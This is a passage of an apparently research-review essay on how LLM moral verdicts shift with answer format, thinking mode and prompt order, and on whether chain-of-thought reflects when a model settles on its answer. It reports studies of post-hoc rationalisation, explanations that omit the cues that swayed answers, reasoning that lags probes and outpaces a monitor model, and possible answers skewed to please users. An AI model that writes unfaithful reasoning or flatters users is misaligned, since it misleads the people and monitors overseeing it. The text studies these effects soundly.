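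Noise may explain part of the weak correlation. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of two measures, meaning how well each would correlate with a repetition of itself, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, they would correlate at only 0.5 even if the underlying preferences were identical. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to each dilemma and found that OLMo-7B's rankings agreed poorly with each other, which could explain much of its mismatch. Most of the other models were more consistent.

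The two tasks also measure different behaviour. A model may choose to disclose Emma's condition because of one strong reason, yet begin a list of arguments with the most familiar one. Long arguments also contain information that their order doesn't show. When Qwen2-7B argued for avoiding conflict, a value it ranked low, it sometimes added counterarguments in favour of respect and trust.

Other researchers disagree about how large the gap between formats is. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature. It cites STONIC, a study of open-weight models that found a median rank correlation of 0.037 (n = 14) between the values in a model's questionnaire answers and those in its free text. It also cites Moore and colleagues, who found multiple-choice and open answers relatively consistent. These studies used different models, questions and definitions of a value, so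 their figures do not measure the same quantity.

Didenko and colleagues had 20 models choose between two defensible actions in scenarios that varied in topic, role and language. A model's score could shift by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed similar. An evaluator may therefore be able to tell which of two models is more traditional, but not how traditional either is. All the questions were binary, so the result does not show that the ranking would stay similar in open text.

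### Moral verdicts with thinking on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 moral scenarios. Each model judged each scenario three times with thinking mode off or at its minimum and three times with it on, and Madur compared the majority verdicts between the two settings. The prompt asked for JSON with a verdict, an ethical theory that supports it, and two or three sentences of reasoning. If a model kept to this order, it wrote those sentences after its verdict, so they could not have influenced the verdict.

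Thinking changed the verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. It changed the ethical theory more often, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. But the theory also varied more than the verdict when a model answered the same prompt again, so this difference does not necessarily mean that reasoning affects justifications more than verdicts.

The models also agreed with each other about equally in both modes. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. With thinking off, all five models gave the same verdict in 79 scenarios, and alpha was 0.08 in the other 21.

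This near-chance agreement on the disputed scenarios is less dramatic than it sounds, because Madur selected them for disagreement. If at least one of five models dissents, at most 6 of the 10 pairs can agree, so alpha could not have been much above 0.2 for any set chosen this way. An average of 5.4 pairs agreed per scenario, which implies that a single model disagreed with the other four in about 15 of the 21 scenarios.

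Thinking raised the average to 6.7 pairs and alpha to 0.23, but this is weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more. The 95% interval for the change in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36, and the result is not significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the paper. Scenarios selected for high disagreement also tend to show less disagreement when tested again, even without thinking. Agreement fell in the unanimous group, where four scenarios were no longer unanimous. Rerunning the disputed scenarios with thinking off would show how much of the improvement is due to selection.

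#### Reasoning that did not take place

Another possible explanation for Claude's stability is that it did little reasoning. It used an average of only 33 tokens of its 1,024-token thinking budget, while Qwen used an average of 2,639. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how substantial reasoning would affect Claude's verdicts.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found the same problem in a much larger experiment. When he requested low-effort reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, Claude Sonnet 5 in 99.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna in 60.5%. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. An evaluator who labels such answers "reasoned" because of the setting would mostly be comparing immediate answers with each other. Evaluators therefore need to report the number of reasoning tokens in each call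 alongside the result.

### Separating a stance from the word "yes"

The main part of Huang's study uses yes-or-no questions. It covers ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 settings, with 1.35 million calls about 20 published moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or causes harm for the sake of a better outcome. A model that approves of that action should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes it. A model that answers "no" to both questions gives no readable verdict.

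Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ be how often the model endorses the course when "yes" means endorsing it, and $p_{\text{no}}$ how often it does so when "no" means endorsing it. Then

$$\text{stance}=p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}-1,\qquad \text{bias}=p_{\text{yes}}-p_{\text{no}}$$

A model that always endorses the course has a stance of 1 and a bias of 0. A model that always answers "no" has a stance of 0 and a bias of −1, because it seems to endorse the course whenever "no" means endorsement.

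The bias can come from the word itself or from where it stands in the prompt. Huang therefore asked every question with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. If the two versions give biases $d_1$ and $d_2$, the parts are

$$\text{word}=\frac{d_1+d_2}{2},\qquad \text{position}=\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.49 with "no" first, the latter calculated from the published components. The average of the two, −0.70, is the bias towards the word "no". The difference between −0.91 and that average, −0.21, is the bias towards whichever option comes last.

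In a yes-no question, "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict, so a model's answers cannot show whether it favours the word or the verdict. Huang separated the two preferences by replacing the words with neutral labels such as A and B and varying which label stood for which verdict. Some models still favoured the affirmative verdict. The table shows results for three models without reasoning, on a scale from −1 to 1.

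| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Due to the word | Due to position | Pull towards the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Luna had the strongest pull towards affirming, but a test that only reversed the question would rank it among the least biased models, because a pull away from the word "yes" can hide a pull towards the verdict it expresses. The two Claude models instead appeared to favour rejecting things, but this tendency almost vanished when the words "yes" and "no" were removed. Their exact values are less certain than Luna's because many of their answers were incomplete or unreadable.

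These figures also depend on the choice of dilemmas. Huang models the two probabilities as

$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance as measured by numerical ratings, $m$ is the strength of the pull, and $s$ is larger for models that hedge more. Suppose that $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2. If the model is undecided, with $\theta=0$, it endorses the course 73% of the time in one version of the question and 27% in the other. If it clearly favours the course, with $\theta=0.8$, the figures are 99% and 95%. The same pull almost disappears from the results when the model has a clear view.

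A small bias can therefore mean that a model is robust or that the dilemmas were too easy for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no word bias, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. Its small overall bias seems to combine a strong bias towards "no" with an opposing bias towards the first option.

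### Verdicts under different instructions

Instructions can affect a model's verdict even when the choice is not between yes and no. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or the post does not contain enough information.

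The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. The researchers tested three changes to this procedure on the same posts. They asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or sent the post with no instructions. In the last case, another model sorted the free reply into one of the five verdicts. The table gives the percentage of verdicts on 100 posts that differed from those given under the standard prompt. The first column shows how often three runs of the standard prompt did not all agree.

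| Model | Standard prompt repeated | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Post alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| Average | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Moving the instructions changed about as many verdicts as asking for an explanation first, even though it gave the models no extra reasoning. The explanation therefore may not be the cause when explanation-first prompting changes a verdict.

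The table probably overstates the effect of the procedure because its first column comes from the full collection of 2,939 posts. More than half of the verdicts in that collection blamed the other party, which was the most stable verdict, whereas the 100 posts contained equal numbers of four verdicts. Repeating the standard prompt on the 100 posts alone would probably have produced more than 8.3% disagreement.

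Sorting the free replies also introduced errors. Two people who checked a sample agreed on the five-way verdict only 66% of the time (a kappa of 0.57), though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply held the narrator at fault. The direction of the changes is therefore clearer than the exact rate. With the standard prompt, 38.2% of verdicts blamed the narrator alone, compared with 9.2% when the models saw only the post. Another 21.0% of the post-only replies gave no verdict, and most of those offered support and practical advice instead.

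### Whether the open or reasoned answer is truer

A longer answer gives the model room to reason and qualify what it says, which is one reason to treat it as the model's real answer. The strongest evidence for this view is that reasoning can reduce biases unrelated to the question. In Huang's experiment, thinking reduced Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias by 0.70 and Haiku 4.5's by 0.31. Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last option fell from 0.13 to 0.02 at its maximum setting, where it used a median of 656 reasoning tokens. The order of the options is morally irrelevant, so reducing this bias is an improvement whichever verdict the model reaches.

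Other biases remained or grew. Sonnet 4.6's pull towards a particular word did not clearly change. GPT-5.4-mini's overall bias rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at a low reasoning setting, then fell to 0.11 at a higher one. Luna's overall bias stayed near −0.08 while its pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, so the simple test would not have shown this improvement.

Madur's results on consistency are similarly mixed. DeepSeek judged ten sets of scenarios that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or age. Its verdicts were inconsistent in three sets with thinking off and in one with thinking on. But when scenarios were reworded, DeepSeek and Claude each gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs with thinking off and on nine with thinking on. These counts are too small to show whether reasoning makes models more or less consistent overall.

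Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, whose verdicts changed 19.4% of the time when the procedure changed. Reasoning therefore does not remove the problem, but it may still reduce it. The study can't settle this because most of these models had no counterpart without reasoning. In the traces the researchers could read, models often rechecked their conclusions. When models rechecked under all three procedures, their verdicts agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 76% when they never rechecked. Rechecking seems to be mostly a sign of a hard case, and probably not the cause of the disagreement, because different models tended to recheck the same posts.

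Open text also has a weakness, because a model's answer may be skewed toward what the user would like to hear. This could explain the fall in blame from 38.2% to 9.2%, since the narrator is also the person asking for advice. But the models may instead have treated the bare post as a request for help and never reached a verdict. Forced verdicts are no more reliable as a standard, because a prompt that offers categories of blame may make models more likely to assign it.

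A better test of whether the models were being tactful would still ask for open advice but have the other party in the conflict tell the story. Siding with the new narrator would suggest that the model supports whoever asks, while still blaming the same person would suggest that its open answers reflect a more stable judgment.

### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

Huang's free-text experiment shows that different methods can agree closely when the task stays the same. The models read a dilemma with two courses of action and stated their decision in their own words. Two judge models from different companies then recorded which course the answering model had chosen in each answer. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned opposite decisions. Both could identify a decision in 97.5% of the answers. The median correlation between these decisions and the numerical ratings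 was 0.87, the same as for the balanced yes-no answers.

The experiments changed different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 55% of verdicts that changed on the Reddit posts. Huang still asked the models to decide between the same two actions, whereas the Reddit experiment removed both the list of options and the request for a verdict. Nair and Wang also changed the request, comparing a decision with an ordered list of arguments. An evaluator can isolate the effect of a closed format only by removing the format and keeping the request the same.

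Agreement across methods makes it unlikely that the answer comes from a quirk of one format, such as a preference for the last option. The methods' verdicts can still differ, because a correlation of 0.87 means only that they order the dilemmas similarly, and one method could produce more answers that favour breaking the rule. Agreement also meets only half of the definition of a belief used here, because it provides no evidence about the model's internal state.

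Agreement between a model's answers also does not show that they are true. If a company trained its model to deny having feelings, the model might answer "no" to "Do you love me?", give the matching answer to the reversed question, and deny it again in a long reply. All three answers could result from the same training, so their agreement would not be independent evidence about whether the model has feelings.

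When the two formats produce different verdicts, the model may have no settled view, one format may distort a view it does have, or the two prompts may in effect be different questions. If verdicts vary as much between repetitions of one prompt as between formats, the format does not explain the disagreement. If each format gives a steady but different verdict, the evaluator can report both, but the answers alone don't show which is closer to a belief. Choosing a format is easier when testing a product. A company whose chatbot gives open-ended advice should test that advice, because it is what users will read.

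## Studies of when the model settles on its answer

Even if a model gives the same answer in several formats, it may not have reached that answer through its written reasoning. Researchers test whether it did by changing the order of the reasoning and the answer, interrupting the reasoning partway, or looking for the answer in the model's activations before the model writes it.

### Answer first or reasoning first

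If a schema puts `answer` before `reasoning`, the reasoning text is written too late to influence the answer, although an earlier thinking phase might have influenced it. Putting `reasoning` first allows the text to influence the answer but does not prove that it did.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured how much accuracy depends on whether the model gives its reasoning or its answer first. They wrote 1,000 problems in which a model has to find three or four numbers hidden in a long passage and combine them in a formula. The easiest formula was X + Y + Z and the hardest was (X − Y × Z) × W. They requested each order in the prompt and did not enforce it with a mask.

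The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at every step. It usually fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence first, so it can write the reasoning before it fills in an answer that appears earlier in the text. In a further test, they made LLaDA fill in the blanks from left to right.

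| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

When Qwen has to give its answer first, its score is in effect a score without chain-of-thought reasoning. LLaDA's score fell much less. With its usual method, LLaDA completed its answer after about 10 of 256 steps on the easiest formula and about 203 on the hardest. But it solved only one of the 109 hardest problems, so delaying the answer does not ensure that the model can work it out.

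Flexible order explains only part of LLaDA's advantage, because LLaDA lost far less accuracy than Qwen even when it had to work from left to right. Training may also matter. Dream-7B, a diffusion model derived from a left-to-right model, lost about 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 67% for Qwen and a few percent for LLaDA. Developers who need to show users the answer first can still use a left-to-right model if it writes the reasoning first and a program then swaps the fields.

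#### The car-wash question

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, reports an even larger drop on a single question. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials of a verification run when a ten-line prompt told it to go through the situation, task, action and result. Jo then tested the same instruction within an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines. The model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

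Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to state a conclusion before reasoning. In a separate manual test, a reply began with "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car has to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. Jo says the reasoning after such an opening justifies the first answer, but in this reply it contradicted that answer. A program that reads only the first line or field would have recorded "Walk" instead of the final recommendation to drive.

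The experiment does not isolate the effect of order, because the long prompt also made the model play a job candidate and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words. If a premature conclusion were the only problem, the replies should still have mentioned afterwards that the car has to be there. None of the 20 replies with the first profile did. Seven of the 20 with the second profile did, but two of those recommended driving, so at most five of the 40 replies resemble the manual test. In most of the others, the model seems never to have written the decisive step.

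#### The order of short questions

An earlier answer can affect a later one even without any reasoning text between them. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave models general rules about invented objects, followed by new facts that could overturn a conclusion. After each fact, the models said whether the conclusion held and then whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. When a fact overturned a conclusion the model had accepted, Gemma-4-31B correctly said 97% of the time that the fact weakened the conclusion. Asking the two questions in reverse order lowered this rate to 26%, and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 80% to 41%.

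Models also tended to stick to their previous answers. In the original order, Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate on facts that supported its earlier answer than on facts that overturned it. With thinking mode on, the difference was about one point. The model answered successive questions in a chat, but a schema with several closed fields could have the same problem.

### Reasoning written to justify an answer

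Post-hoc rationalisation is reasoning that justifies an answer the model reached in some other way. Jo summarises early evidence from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 used cues in the prompt to push models towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the cues.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the 2023 study that replaced reasoning with dots, also used early answering, which means cutting off the chain of thought and asking for an answer at that point. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the whole chain, the remaining sentences probably did not determine it. This often happened on questions that mainly required knowledge. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) later used realistic prompts and found post-hoc rationalisation at rates of 7% to 13% in production models.

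A model that fills in `answer` first writes its explanation with the answer already in view. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied a similar situation, in which a model receives a question and a finished answer and has to write reasoning that connects them. They measured how strongly the answer steers the text with

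$$A_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Bigl[H(\,\cdot\mid Q,R_{<t})-H(\,\cdot\mid Q,A,R_{<t})\Bigr]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer and $R$ the reasoning. $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. $A_{\text{traj}}$ is high if giving the model the answer makes each token much easier to predict.

When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but $A_{\text{traj}}$ rose. They suggest the model had to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Reasoning can therefore look more independent of the answer while depending on it more. An evaluator cannot rule out rationalisation by checking the wording.

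### Three ways to detect an early answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined early answering with evidence from inside the model. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on two four-option multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) and GPQA-Diamond (a harder subset of GPQA). It used three methods to predict the model's final answer at many points in each reasoning trace.

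The first method trained a probe to predict the final letter from reasoning traces cut off at random points. The probe combined the activations of all tokens before the cutoff. On MMLU, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions, compared with 32% for a simpler probe that read one token at a time. The same kind of probe trained on random letters reached 28%, which is about chance. This suggests that the successful probe read information already in the model rather than solving the questions itself.

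To force an early answer, the software ended the reasoning and began a JSON object, stopping just after the opening quotation mark of the `answer` field. The researchers then compared the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. The experiment therefore directly tests the kind of constrained answer that evaluators often use, a forced choice read from the first token.

The third method used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor that received only the question and the reasoning text so far. Its instructions were to name the letter that the text was leaning towards, or reply "N/A" if there was no clear sign, without solving the question itself.

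If the probe and the forced answer predict the final letter long before the monitor can, the model's internal state contains information about its answer that is not yet in the text. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning that follows "performative".

### Why MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident in one option from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answer were much less accurate at first, and the accuracy of all three methods rose gradually.

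The researchers summarised this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near 0 in the table means the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as the other method's.

| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
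| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions. MMLU mostly tests recall, so a large model can often retrieve the answer while it processes the question. GPQA-Diamond more often requires several steps, and the model may need to write down one result before it can work out the next.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A hard test does not guarantee that the answer forms late, since GPT-OSS-120B still had a gap of about 0.2 on GPQA-Diamond. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on that test, at least one of the probe and the forced answer already matched the final letter on about 60% of questions, compared with about 44% for two independent random guesses.

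The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions. The monitor was instructed that replying "N/A" was better than guessing too early, and that a neutral review of the options was not evidence of a preference. A less cautious monitor might have predicted the answer sooner. The model may also have been checking an answer it already favoured, which would be reasonable. "Performative" therefore describes a delay between the model's internal state and its text, and the experiment does not show that the model was hiding anything.

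Signs of doubt in the text were usually informative. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer was at least 90% throughout. These traces contained about 20 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or corrections per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the others. The timing was less consistent, as these signs sometimes appeared before the probe's prediction changed and sometimes after.

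If an evaluator permits only a short answer, the letter a model is forced to give at the start of an easy question will often match the one it would choose after reasoning. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On a hard question, the model may not have settled on an answer yet, so the forced letter may be little more than a guess.

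### How far ahead models plan

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found little sign that models settle on an answer early in tasks that require many steps. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model they had trained on the 12 tasks in the study. Their probe used the activations at one token to predict the final answer, the next few tokens or the total length of the reasoning.

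One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The models counted through the list in writing. One digit before the end, the probe gave the correct final answer a probability of only 0.51 for both models, which is about chance. Immediately after the last digit, this rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the trained model. The probe found no sign that the models had worked out the answer in advance, although they could see the whole list from the beginning.

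The probe did find early signs of the answer on MMLU and on a test of everyday knowledge, which agrees with *Reasoning Theater*. Xu and colleagues describe these signs as a vague impression, because on almost all tasks the early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave with thinking off. However, their probe may have missed information, because Boppana and colleagues' simple one-token probe also did badly on MMLU, where a probe that combined many tokens succeeded. The result for counting digits is better supported, since the models scored close to chance on that task when they had to answer without written reasoning.

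Xu and colleagues also used the early signs to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning. With a strict confidence threshold, it skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the everyday-knowledge questions, 12.4% of MMLU, 1.2% of GPQA and none of the digit-counting problems. Average accuracy across all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 points, but the model skipped reasoning on just 2.8% of questions overall. The pattern across tasks is therefore better evidence than the small accuracy loss that some answers are available early.

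### When further reasoning stops mattering

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the point beyond which further steps no longer influence the answer. They inserted an error into one step of a chain of thought, such as changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleted all later steps. They then measured how far this reduced the model's confidence in the correct answer:

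$$\text{NLDD}=\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

The margin $m$ is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, adjusted for the model's usual spread of logits. If the error reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If the margin rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50, meaning the model became more confident after the change.

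Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon as the step with the highest average score, excluding the first step. They tested three models on 100 examples each of grade-school mathematics, bracket matching and logical deduction from invented rules (PrOntoQA). The table shows the horizon for each model on each task.

| Task and total steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
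| GSM8K, 8 steps | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Bracket matching, 12 steps | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA, 16 steps | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The researchers place the horizon at 70% to 85% of the chain, but the figures in the table range from 63% to 100%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so no later reasoning could be unnecessary. The definition also guarantees a horizon in every chain, because one step must have the highest score even if later steps matter almost as much. For DeepSeek-Coder on GSM8K, though, the influence fell to nearly zero after the peak.

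Deleting the later steps makes a low score harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it may mean either that the model relies little on the corrupted step or that the earlier steps were already enough to determine the answer. In the second case, the model has settled on its answer by that point, but the earlier reasoning may still have produced it.

On PrOntoQA, the average score was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma, although all three models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. Errors in the reasoning made Gemma more confident in the right answer, so its accuracy did not depend on correct reasoning.

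### Whether these methods reveal a belief

A probe can find information that the model does not use. Ye and colleagues give a possible example from bracket matching, where a probe read the current nesting depth from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems. The example is weaker than it seems, because the reasoning text states the depth at each step and the probe may have picked it up from there, and because knowing the depth is not enough to tell which bracket comes next.

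The same objection applies to Boppana and colleagues' probes. Their test with random letters suggests that the information was in the model, but none of their three methods tests whether changing the activations changes the answer. Brauer and colleagues ran such a test in their filler experiment by copying internal states from one question to another. A similar test at the beginning of an MMLU trace could show whether the early information helps determine the final letter.

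A probe can accurately predict the answer a model is leaning towards, but further reasoning can still change that answer. On an MMLU question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. DeepSeek-R1 then identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

Forcing an early answer has a different weakness. It may create a commitment that the model did not have, because it always yields one of the four letters, even when the model has no answer yet. It also interrupts the reasoning at a point where the model would not normally stop. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, forced answers became less accurate predictors of the final choice in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model may have relied too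 heavily on whatever it was working out at that moment.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by looking at the probabilities of all the options, since a nearly even split suggests that the model has not settled on any of them. The evaluator can also force an answer at several points in the same trace, using a separate copy each time so that no forced answer becomes part of the later reasoning. If the same option is the most probable at every point, the model probably settled on it early.

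Agreement between a probe and a forced answer is stronger evidence than either alone, because the two methods can fail for different reasons. DeepSeek-R1's early answers on MMLU therefore come close to beliefs in the sense used here, although the researchers did not test whether the answers stay the same when the question is reworded. Both probing studies of early answers used questions with a fixed set of answers, and Xu and colleagues converted mathematics problems to multiple choice to get them. Neither study shows how early a model settles on an opinion or on an answer it has to phrase itself.
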